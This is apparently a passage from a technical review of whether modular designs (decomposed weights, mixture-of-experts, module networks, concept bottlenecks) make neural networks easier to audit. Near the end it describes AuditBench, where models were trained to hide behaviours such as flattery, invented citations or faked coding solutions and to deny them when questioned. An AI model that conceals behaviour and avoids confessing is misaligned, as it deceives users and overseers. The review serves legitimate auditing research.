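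The two decomposition methods gave different results on a larger toy network, which calculates 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Both found 100 parts in the matrix leading into the neurons, one for each function. In the matrix leading out, the attribution-based method found about 100 parts, while the stochastic method found 50 that were always active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single block. They think the attribution-based method went wrong because k was badly chosen. But the stochastic method also split the block into about 100 pieces when they set the penalty on importance too high. They could recognise this as a mistake because the rebuilt network also became less accurate. A reasonable setting may be harder to recognise in a language model, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

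When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the language model always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. Transcoders, a rival method that trains a wider substitute for each layer, used more features whenever more were available. A stable count is good evidence against needless splitting, though two runs could still find different sets of pieces of the same size. The researchers also need to group the pieces that belong to one mechanism. They did not carefully tune one setting of their grouping method, and the method can't detect that two pieces belong together if they act at different positions in a text.

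The pieces are also much smaller than skills. In one attention layer, some respond to the word "it" or to punctuation. One pair is active almost everywhere and makes several attention heads attend to the previous token. Such general pieces serve many tasks. The circuits for choosing "her" and for closing an angle bracket share a piece in the top layer that helps attention reach the previous token. An auditor who removed all the pieces in the bracket circuit would probably also affect pronouns. Of the 150 pieces in the "her" circuit, 95 also appear at the same positions in the circuit for "his" after "The prince lost".

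A single fact may be stored in more than one piece. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, about Tiger Woods and golf and about Kobe Bryant and basketball. Suppressing a direction that was active only for "Woods" made "golf" less likely and had little effect on the basketball sentence. But the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. An auditor who wanted to remove the connection would have to look for both the link from Woods to golf and the link from golf to Woods. Christensen and Smith also warn that when a decomposition covers only a few examples, training can write new calculations into the unused pieces. They added an objective to prevent this, because those calculations would not be part of the original model.

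Scale is a further limit. The largest models in this research are large only when the method treats a small part of them:

| Approach | Model | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic decomposition (Christensen and Smith) | GPT-2 small | Behaviour on two sentences |
| Decomposition with a worst-case search (Bushnaq and colleagues) | 67 million parameters | All attention and MLP matrices |
| Training with most weights at zero (Gao and colleagues) | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | The whole model, for Python code |

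In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a weight matrix with the product of two matrices made mostly of zeros, so that each component between them has few inputs and outputs. Their method needs less than 1 per cent of the training data used by the methods they compared it with. They tested it on the largest model in this line of work so far, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its matrices. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small, where they had to retrain the remaining weights because small errors in each matrix can add up. In their tests on single matrices, the original form of Bushnaq and colleagues' worst-case method wasn't accurate enough for a fair comparison of circuits.

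These methods therefore don't yet make built-in modules unnecessary. They can give an auditor parts that are easier to understand than neurons or arbitrary blocks, and in a few cases an explanation precise enough to predict a fault. But the auditor would still have to work out which parts make up a skill and what else those parts do. With built-in modules, the auditor at least knows in advance where one part ends and the next begins. The two approaches could also be combined. Gao and colleagues suggest training mixtures of experts with sparse weights, partly to save computing power and partly because a network that runs only a few experts at a time may be less likely to mix unrelated calculations.

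## Whether the experts in language models correspond to skills

A typical layer of a mixture-of-experts language model has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large MLP. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers with 128 experts each, and runs eight experts per layer for every token. Because the architecture defines the experts, an auditor can list all 6,144 of them without clustering or decomposition. But, as with any built-in module, an expert's function may not match a skill on the auditor's list.

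### How a router chooses

For a token whose activity on entering the layer is x, the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. The router gives each expert a score by multiplying x by a learned matrix. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and gives the rest a weight of zero. In many models the weight of a chosen expert is

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

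where s is the score and the sum runs over the chosen experts. Suppose that four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router keeps two. The first gets a weight of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, and the second gets 0.27. If the first expert's output on one channel is 4 and the second's is −2, the layer adds 0.73 × 4 − 0.27 × 2, or about 2.4, to that channel. The other two experts do not run at all.

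Like the competing modules of Rossigneux and Haroun, the experts need a counterweight, or a few of them would take most of the tokens. Developers usually add a load-balancing penalty, such as

n · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one choice per token, the penalty is 1 for an even spread and 4 if every token goes to the same expert. The penalty can work against specialisation. If training computes it over a single article about chemistry, the router has to spread chemistry over all the experts.

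*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict between spreading load evenly across experts and letting them specialise. It used Wikipedia articles in eight languages, chosen for their different scripts. The model had 32 experts and used four at a time, so each language could have four experts to itself. The paper defined purity as the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. When the penalty for uneven load covered one sequence of text at a time, a more even load meant lower purity. When it covered 64 sequences at once, the experts could be both evenly busy and specialised.

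Falke and colleagues also reserved experts for each language by hand. Of the settings they tried for this split, predictions were worst when every token had to go to its own language's experts. They were best when only about half the tokens were restricted this way and the rest, such as digits and punctuation, could go to any expert, so some sharing helped even though the data divide cleanly by language.

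### The dispute over ordinary mixtures

Researchers have proposed at least four descriptions of what experts learn when nobody assigns them a role. If experts specialize in subjects, the word "the" in a chemistry article should go to an expert on chemistry. If they specialize in types of token, it should go to the same expert as "the" in a football report. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that both views are incomplete and that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) argues that the network's internal geometry determines where the word goes, and that this need not match any human category.

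If a language model's experts specialize by subject, an auditor could examine the chemistry experts separately. If they specialize by token type, nearly every skill uses nearly every expert, and the boundaries between experts are of little help to the auditor.

Whether experts correspond to skills may also vary between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared the weight that each expert receives on Hebrew and on English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2 per cent of experts received measurably more weight on one language than on the other. The share was about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

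### Probing an expert's neurons

Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside the experts. They tested whether a single neuron is enough to recognise a concept, or whether the concept is spread over many. Their 58 concepts included parts of speech, elements of LaTeX, programming constructs such as loops, and simple properties of text such as capital letters. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it, and scored every neuron j by

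aⱼ = |average activity on examples − average activity on other tokens|

They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on only the k highest-scoring neurons, with k between 1 and 64. If the probe works at k = 1, one neuron represents the concept almost alone, but if it needs dozens of neurons, the representation is distributed.

The measure of success was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

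Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true examples that it finds. Herbst and colleagues ran the probes on six mixtures and six dense models, paired by the number of parameters active per token. The mixtures did better in all four concept categories. Their lead was largest at k = 1, where their experts often scored close to the maximum.

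A mixture also has more total parameters than a dense model with the same number active, which could explain its higher scores. Herbst and colleagues therefore compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its 7 billion. OLMoE's neurons still scored higher. Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which runs 2 of its 8 experts, scored higher than the dense models but lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128.

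### Two problems with the comparison

The probes on each expert saw only the tokens that the router had sent to it, while the probes on dense layers saw all tokens. Suppose a neuron responds to both digits and legal terms, but the router never sends its expert any legal terms. The neuron will look like a clean detector of digits, whereas in a dense layer it would respond to both and score badly. The probe is adequate if the auditor only wants to know what the neuron does in use, since the neuron never runs on legal text. But the result depends on the router's filtering as well as the neuron, so it does not show that the neuron itself has one meaning.

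The filter can also upset the balance between examples and other tokens. The paper describes balancing the sample before filtering it but not afterwards. A probe that labels every token an example has an F1 score of 0.67 when half the tokens are examples. If 90 per cent of the tokens the router sends to an expert are examples, the same probe scores 0.95.

The other problem is selection. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues trained a probe on every expert in every layer and reported the best. This gave them 6,144 candidates in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 36 layers in the dense Qwen3-4B. The experts' test sets are also smaller. An average Qwen expert receives one token in sixteen, or about 310 of the 5,000. A quarter of the tokens are held back for testing, which is about 78 for an average expert and 1,250 for a dense layer.

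Picking the best of many probes can overstate its accuracy. As a rough calculation, if every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 80 per cent and their errors were independent, the best of the 6,144 experts would appear to be right about 95 per cent of the time by luck alone, and the best of the 36 layers about 82 per cent. The trend with sparser routing has the same weakness, because Mixtral has only 256 experts and each processes a quarter of the tokens.

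The finding could still be right. Herbst and colleagues cite earlier experiments on toy models in which sparser routing reduced superposition, which is an independent reason to expect some effect. A fairer test would rebalance the filtered tokens, choose the best expert on one set and score it on another, and give the dense layers the same filtered tokens.

### Labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, a short label might describe the whole expert. To test this, Herbst and colleagues measured each expert's effect on a token as gᵢ · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, its routing weight times the size of its output. They gave a language model the 20 snippets where the expert's effect was greatest, along with the words the expert made more likely, and asked for a label of 3 to 12 words. A language model then had to use the label to pick out the expert's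 snippets from a set of 20, half of which came from other experts in the same layer.

The researchers labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9. Accepting all 20 snippets would score 0.67, so 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. One OLMoE expert, labelled "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers", scored a perfect 1.0. Another completes terms from role-playing games.

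One failed label described an expert as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming, but the expert dealt with verbs of all kinds after words such as "to" and "will". The labelling model had based the label on a few vivid cases. Every snippet the scorer accepted was correct, but it found only one in ten of the correct snippets, for an F1 score of 0.18. An auditor who relied on the label would have missed most of what the expert does.

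Even accurate labels may not describe an expert's typical behavior, because the snippets used to write and score them came from the expert's 40 strongest cases in 2 million tokens of text. Many labels are also nearly the same. In one layer of the model ERNIE, 22 of the 64 labels begin with "mid-word", "sub-word" or a close variant, so an auditor tracing a fault in the handling of chemical names would find several experts whose labels fit.

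To test whether the labels describe the experts' effect on the output, the researchers had a language model write 20 test phrases for each of 30 OLMoE experts, then checked the phrases by hand. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert on idioms should act at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that did most to promote the target word. But only eight of the 64 experts run on each token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On phrases written for other experts, the router did not select it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for an average expert. The contrast between the two sets of phrases supports the labels, but it doesn't show what the model loses without the expert, because the researchers didn't switch any experts off.

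Herbst and colleagues' main numerical evidence for narrow operations compares the words an expert promotes with the average for its layer. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and scored how unusual each expert's mix of groups was, from 0 to 1. The LaTeX expert scored 0.049 with 10 groups and 0.349 with 5,000. They conclude from such results that late experts perform precise tasks rather than cover broad subjects. However, dividing the groups more finely can raise this kind of score but not lower it, so some of the increase would appear whatever the experts did. They subtract the score expected from random sampling, but that corrects for a different problem. The labels and individual cases are better evidence for their view.

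### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the fact that the router is just a matrix. If P is that matrix and h₁ and h₂ are the activities of two tokens, then

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any difference. If the activities differ by 0.1 and ‖P‖ is 3, no expert's score can differ by more than 0.3, and the two tokens will probably go to the same experts. The researchers prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. The reverse does not hold. Tokens with very different activity can still go to the same experts, because the matrix ignores many of the differences.

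Experts can still specialise if this argument is right. If the earlier layers place chemistry texts close together, a router that follows geometry will send them to the same experts. But the argument leaves no reason to expect routing to be easier to understand than the activity that drives it.

Their measurements show that routing can be far from an obvious division by content. They took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition problems in mathematics, and compared which experts the solutions used in three mixtures. For each solution they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 per cent of the routing. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts they share divided by the number that appear in either. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60 per cent, and so did solutions to different problems by the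 same model, so who wrote a solution mattered about as much as which problem it solved. All the texts were competition mathematics, though, so the result is little evidence about whether mathematics and, say, law use different experts.

A model can also use its experts differently when it reads and when it writes. In its later layers, the open model gpt-oss-20b used the same experts to read an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, but the pattern changed once it began to answer the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error by less than 10 per cent on prompts but substantially on the model's answers. An auditor who judged those experts by their activity on prompts would have thought most of them unimportant. The researchers found no comparable collapse in ERNIE.

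### Several narrow jobs in one expert

An expert could have a clear set of jobs from several subjects. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calls this superposed specialisation. Text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. As with features in superposition, topics that seldom appear together interfere less, which favours giving each expert unrelated topics.

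To test the idea, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few items in a large dictionary of features. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. A single-subject expert would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The average was 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, both closer to the random figure than to one. However, one group is a strict standard, since an expert on programming might well have features for comments, loops and file names in different groups.

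Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found more order. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because that output is a weighted sum over experts, each active feature divides exactly into contributions from them:

strength of feature = Σ gⱼ · (w · uⱼ) + b

Here uⱼ is the output of expert j, w is the direction that the autoencoder reads for this feature, and b is a constant. Zhuo and colleagues counted an expert as dominating a feature if, on average, it supplied at least a fifth of the feature's positive contributions. In each layer, between 57 and 62 per cent of about a million features had exactly one dominating expert. Most pairs of experts shared almost no features. In the middle layer they studied, one expert mainly handled Java and Android code, another handled code for web pages, and a third handled geography and weather.

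Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router choose an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues studied what the expert produces. These can differ within a single expert. The LaTeX expert, for example, receives tokens of nearly every kind but promotes only a few closing symbols. Lange and colleagues found the same difference between upstream and downstream groupings in much simpler networks. The two studies of experts also used different models and layers, so their results do not conflict directly. By either measure, one expert covers a great deal. In the layer with the Java expert, the average expert dominates about 9,000 features.

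Skills may not follow the boundaries between experts, so *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks for subject specialisation in neurons, within and across experts.

### Training experts to work in groups

Ordinary training does not encourage the router to send tokens on the same subject to the same experts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) encourages this by making all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. Most documents have one subject, so document boundaries stand in for subject labels. Other methods assign experts to labelled data in advance, which requires someone to choose the categories.

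The pool for a document of T tokens contains the d experts with the highest average routing probability:

pool = top d of (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

The router then selects each token's k experts from the pool. It sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and scales up the others so that they add to 1. Suppose a document has two tokens, the pool holds two experts, and each token uses one. The router gives four experts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 for the first token, and 0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0.5 for the second. The averages are 0.3, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.25, so the pool contains the first two experts. Without the pool, the second token would have used the fourth expert. It uses the second expert instead, whose probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

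During training, the pool size is drawn at random for each document, from the eight experts that a token uses up to all 127 that the router can choose. One more expert is always on. A model trained with a fixed pool of 32 did well only when it ran with about 32 experts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, it scored 36.6 with 32 experts but 33.6 with all the experts. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all of them. Load balancing also had to cover many documents at once, or it would have pushed each document's tokens towards experts outside its pool.

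The main model has 14 billion parameters, uses 1 billion of them per token, and trained on 1 trillion tokens. Wang, Bhagia and Min describe its overall performance as matching that of an ordinary mixture with the same design and data:

| Test | Ordinary mixture | EMO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 | −0.8 |
| Five tests with written answers (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
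| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 | −1.9 |

EMO scores lower on four of the five lines. It also scored lower on the same four in a shorter run on 130 billion tokens, by 0.3 to 1.8 points, so the difference is probably a small but real drop in performance and not noise.

### Keeping a quarter of the experts

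EMO's advantage appears when experts are removed. For each subject, the researchers ranked the experts in each layer by their average routing probability on about 100 to 1,400 sample questions, depending on the subject, then kept the highest-ranked ones and deleted the rest. EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average with 25 per cent of the experts and about 3 with 12.5 per cent, while the ordinary mixture lost about 10 and 15. A loss of 15 points from 42.4 would leave the ordinary mixture barely above the 25 that guessing scores on MMLU.

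EMO's scores before any retraining were:

| Experts kept in each layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

A more elaborate way of choosing experts did not fix the ordinary mixture's poor performance at small sizes, so the difference comes from training, not from a poor choice of experts. An existing model can acquire some of this structure late in training. An ordinary mixture that had trained on 1 trillion tokens, and then used the document pools only for a final 50 billion, scored 38.8 on MMLU with 32 experts, compared with 41.4 for EMO.

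The groups in EMO also seem to correspond more closely to subjects. The researchers clustered tokens by how they were routed and had an AI system describe each cluster. The clusters in the ordinary mixture were for things like prepositions and proper names, while those in EMO were for subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics.

Keeping only one group of experts can show that the group is sufficient for a subject such as biology, but not that it is necessary, because the deleted experts might also have been able to answer the questions. The averages also leave out the "other" category, a mixture of topics with no common subject. In the shorter run, groups of 32 and 8 experts did worse in this category than small models trained from scratch. The researchers take this as a sign that the groups are specialised, which is plausible, but the result also means the method works only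 when a task has a recognisable subject.

That limit matters for auditing because many of the skills that concern auditors, such as deceiving a reader or planning over many steps, appear in documents on every topic. Dividing text by document sorts it by topic, so nothing in EMO's training encourages the model to keep such a skill in one group of experts. Each group also depends on the attention layers and the always-on expert, which all topics share.

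In a preliminary experiment, the researchers retrained a group of 32 experts separately, then put it back into the full model in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the retrained group did alone. One likely reason is that the router could again send tokens to the other experts. A module that passes a test in isolation may therefore behave differently once it is back in the full model. The researchers do not report whether the replacement harmed performance on other subjects.

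They also suggest that EMO would be easier to monitor. If a model answered a mathematics question while relying heavily on experts for creative writing, a developer could investigate the mismatch. They did not test this, so it is unknown how often a mismatch would indicate a real fault, or how many faults would occur without one. If EMO's routing changes between reading and writing, as it does in gpt-oss-20b, the monitor would have to track routing throughout the answer, not just in the prompt.

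## Whether auditors do better when modules have assigned roles

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts network, an expert gets a label only after training, when someone inspects what it does. Engineers can instead give each module a name and a job before training, then train the network to use the modules. This helps auditors only if the modules do the jobs they were assigned and auditors who can see the modules find more faults than auditors who can't.

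### Find the dogs, keep the black ones, count

A neural module network answers a question by running a short program in which the steps are small trained networks. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

Suppose the picture has a black dog, a brown dog and a black cat, each in its own box. The find module should output 1, 1 and 0 as the probabilities that the boxes hold a dog. The filter module takes those numbers and should return 1, 0 and 0. The counts are then 2 and 1, so the sentence is false. If the network got this wrong, an auditor could read the output of each step to find the one that failed.

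But training usually rewards only the final answer, so a module can drift from its assigned role. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured this drift in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. They marked the correct boxes for every step in 536 examples and compared them with the modules' outputs. They also supplied the correct program for each sentence, so any mismatch came from the modules and not from a bad choice of steps.

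| Version of the network | Accuracy of answers | F1 of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counter that also sees the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counter that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with modules that see only their own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with practice for find and filter instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

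The most accurate version had by far the worst steps. Its counter received image features as well as the find module's probabilities, so it could find the objects itself. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counter still arrived at the correct total of three. An auditor who relied on the steps would have misunderstood how the model got that answer.

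Without access to the image, the counter depends on the earlier steps, which then have to improve. The simplest such counter adds up the probabilities for all the boxes, so twenty boxes at 5 per cent each count as one object even if none is there. The other changes address different ways that modules' jobs can merge. A language model's representation of a word also carries information about the words around it, so when the phrase is "red car", the find module may select only red cars and leave the filter module with nothing to do. Hiding the other words prevents this. For the extra practice, Subramanian and colleagues used a separate set of questions with labelled boxes, which let them reward the find and filter modules for their own outputs.

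Together the changes lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and raised the F1 score from 0.11 to 0.47. The highest possible F1 score was 0.89, because the boxes the network had to choose from did not always fit the objects. The best version's find module also worked much better on common things than on rare ones. It scored 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins, so an auditor who had checked it on dogs would have learned very little about how well it found safety pins.

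In a second network, which answered questions about passages of text, supervising some of the steps made them more faithful without making the answers worse. It also helped with unfamiliar questions, raising the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when training covered questions about maximums and the test covered minimums. The picture network showed no such benefit, and its least faithful version tended to do best on new combinations of steps. Modules that perform their assigned roles are easier to audit, but they don't reliably improve the network's performance.

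### When a concept score carries more than its name

Concept bottleneck models have a simpler structure and stricter limits on what passes between their parts. One part turns the input into scores for named concepts, such as "striped chest" for a photograph of a bird. A second part, the head, predicts the label from those scores alone. A person who sees that the network has missed the stripes can set the "striped chest" score to 1 and see how the prediction changes.

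The scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, which leaves room for hidden messages. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies. Whether the cancer has spread matters for treatment but isn't one of the concepts. To put numbers on it, suppose that the network gives every aggressive tumour a score of 0.60 on the concept "aggressive" if the cancer has not spread, and 0.62 if it has. Both scores round to yes, so the concept is always right. The head could then compute

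50 × score − 30.5

and recommend the stronger treatment when the result is positive. A score of 0.60 gives −0.5 and a score of 0.62 gives +0.5. The recommendation depends entirely on a difference of 0.02 that has nothing to do with the name of the concept. If a doctor confirms that the tumour is aggressive and sets the score to 1, the result is 19.5, and every such patient gets the stronger treatment.

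Researchers call this leakage. The measure that Parisini and colleagues propose for a single concept is

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the network's score, c is the true value of the concept, y is the label, H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of the patients with aggressive tumours need the stronger treatment. Among these patients, c is always 1 and so gives no information about the treatment, while ĉ determines it. The leakage is therefore (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum.

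Early experiments showed that leakage happens. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used data in which the concepts had no bearing on the label, so a bottleneck that passed on only concept information could do no better than chance. Networks with graded scores were still highly accurate, but rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent.

The 2025 measurements show that ordinary tests can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of simple shapes. Both predicted every concept correctly and scored nearly the same on the task itself. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which ought to make no difference. The first network's score didn't drop, but the second scored 67 percentage points below a head trained on the true concepts. The only difference in training was that the second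 network's objective gave concepts a tenth as much weight.

Leakage also increased when the list of concepts left out something the task needed (in 14 of 15 comparisons) and when the head was too simple for the task (in 7 of 9). In both cases, the head can't do the task well using scores that represent only their assigned concepts, so training encodes extra information in the scores.

Some newer designs give the network more room to do this. A concept embedding model passes on a whole list of numbers for each concept instead of one score. In earlier experiments that Parisini and colleagues cite, removing up to 90 per cent of the concepts from such a model left its accuracy at identifying birds essentially unchanged, which is hard to explain if the named concepts were doing the work. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the same leakage measure to four designs, with one training run each:

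| Design | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.108 |
| ECBM | 0.002 |

The low leakage score in the last row is not a success. An ECBM predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information. An auditor has to check that the prediction passes through the concepts before a low leakage score means much.

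### What it costs to stop the leak

The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the two parts separately and round every concept score to 0 or 1. The part that detects concepts is then trained without the label, and scores of 0.60 and 0.62 both become 1. Parisini and colleagues treat such networks as free of leakage by construction and measured leakage scores close to zero. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) expresses less confidence, citing earlier work in which rounded concepts that were irrelevant to the task still carried information about the label.

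Rounding also tends to lower accuracy. Some designers recover it by adding a side channel, a second path that carries unnamed information from the input to the head. An auditor then again can't tell from the named concepts what produced the output, because it could depend mostly on the unnamed path. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that when such a network relies on its concepts alone, its accuracy can fall substantially. The size of that fall gives auditors a rough idea of how much the concepts leave out.

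Putting more weight on the concepts during training reduced leakage but never eliminated it in the networks with graded scores, and too much weight made the task hard to learn. Parisini and colleagues recommend first checking whether the true concepts predict the label. If no head can predict the label well from them, and nobody can add the missing concepts, the task doesn't suit this kind of network.

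An auditor who gets a finished network can run the replacement test, which fills in the true concepts and checks whether accuracy drops. In an ordinary concept bottleneck, a drop is a sure sign of leakage, but there can be leakage without a drop. In concept embedding models, the test can even be misleading, because a model with more leakage may respond better to corrections.

### Whether people notice the faults

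In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) made the most direct comparison of people using a modular and a non-modular network. They compared their own neural module network with MAC, which also works in steps but uses the same general-purpose unit for each one. Both networks answered questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects.

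Paid evaluators saw which words and which parts of the image each network attended to at every step. In one test they rated how clear the steps were, from 1 to 4. In the other they predicted whether the network's answer was right, without seeing the answer. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Network | Clarity | Right or wrong predicted correctly | Network's own accuracy |
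|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, trained on expert programs | 3.47 | 54.5% (± 6.9) | 96.5% |
| Modular, trained on answers only | 3.33 | 62.5% (± 6.7) | 93.0% |
| MAC, not modular | 2.46 | 56.5% (± 6.9) | 98.9% |

People found the modular steps much clearer, but their predictions beat guessing by more than the margin of error only for the second network. Those predictions were 6 points better than the ones for MAC, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points on the difference. People's predictions were worst for the network whose steps they found clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to imitate the experts' programs without solving the problems that way, a fault that Subramanian and colleagues later measured. An auditor's feeling of understanding is therefore poor evidence that an audit worked.

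The networks also differed in accuracy and in the number of steps they showed, so this isn't a fair test of modularity. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using the same network throughout and varying what people could see. Its 705 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or sparrows as one of two species. The network was wrong about two of every ten items.

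| What participants saw | Emails sorted correctly | Sparrows sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The network's label | 81% | 79% |
| The label and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The label and concepts they could edit | 83% | 83% |

The concepts did not give a statistically significant advantage over the label alone in either study. The items that the network got wrong matter most for auditing. On those emails, people who saw the concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label. This difference is the best sign in these experiments that named parts help people catch errors, but it only just reached significance and did not recur with the sparrows. About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding those people raises the group's sparrow score to 86 per cent, significantly above the score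 for the label alone, but people who edit may simply be trying harder.

Concepts can also make people too trusting. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played blackjack with advice from a network. Players who saw the network's concepts agreed with it more often and made somewhat better moves than players who saw only its advice. Players who edited the concepts agreed with the network 87 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for players who did not, but they did not play significantly better. Agreeing more often helps when the network is right, but auditors also need to notice its mistakes.

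### Scoring a search for hidden behaviour

In all of these studies, people judged one answer at a time. An audit is harder because nobody tells the auditor what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for testing auditing. The researchers trained each model to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. They used either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or documents that describe it, then trained the model not to confess using one of two methods. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour and training methods.

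The auditor is an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then gives ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model decides whether any of the ten is correct. The agent repeats this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. A tool's score is the share of audits in which the agent found the behaviour.

The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with chat alone. The best addition, a tool that generates many pieces of unfinished text for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examine the model's internals were less useful overall and sometimes harmful, although they helped in particular cases. With a sparse autoencoder, for example, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Another model faked solutions to programming problems. The same tool brought up features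 about programming contests, but the agent still asked generic questions and missed the behaviour. An agent could similarly fail to make use of a clearly named module.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Researchers comparing modular and ordinary networks could easily mistake the effect of different planting methods for an effect of the network's design.

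Neither AuditBench nor the studies that trained networks for separation gave auditors a modular and an ordinary network of equal ability, with the same fault in each, and asked them to find the fault. AuditBench's models are all versions of ordinary language models. The separation studies, such as the one by Golechha and colleagues, measured the networks but not how well anyone could audit them.

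### A matched audit

A fair experiment would need at least four groups of auditors and two kinds of network:

| Group | Network | What the auditor can switch off or inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | Individual units and layers |
| 2 | Ordinary | Arbitrary blocks, presented as modules |
| 3 | Modular | The real modules, without names |
| 4 | Modular | The real modules, with names |

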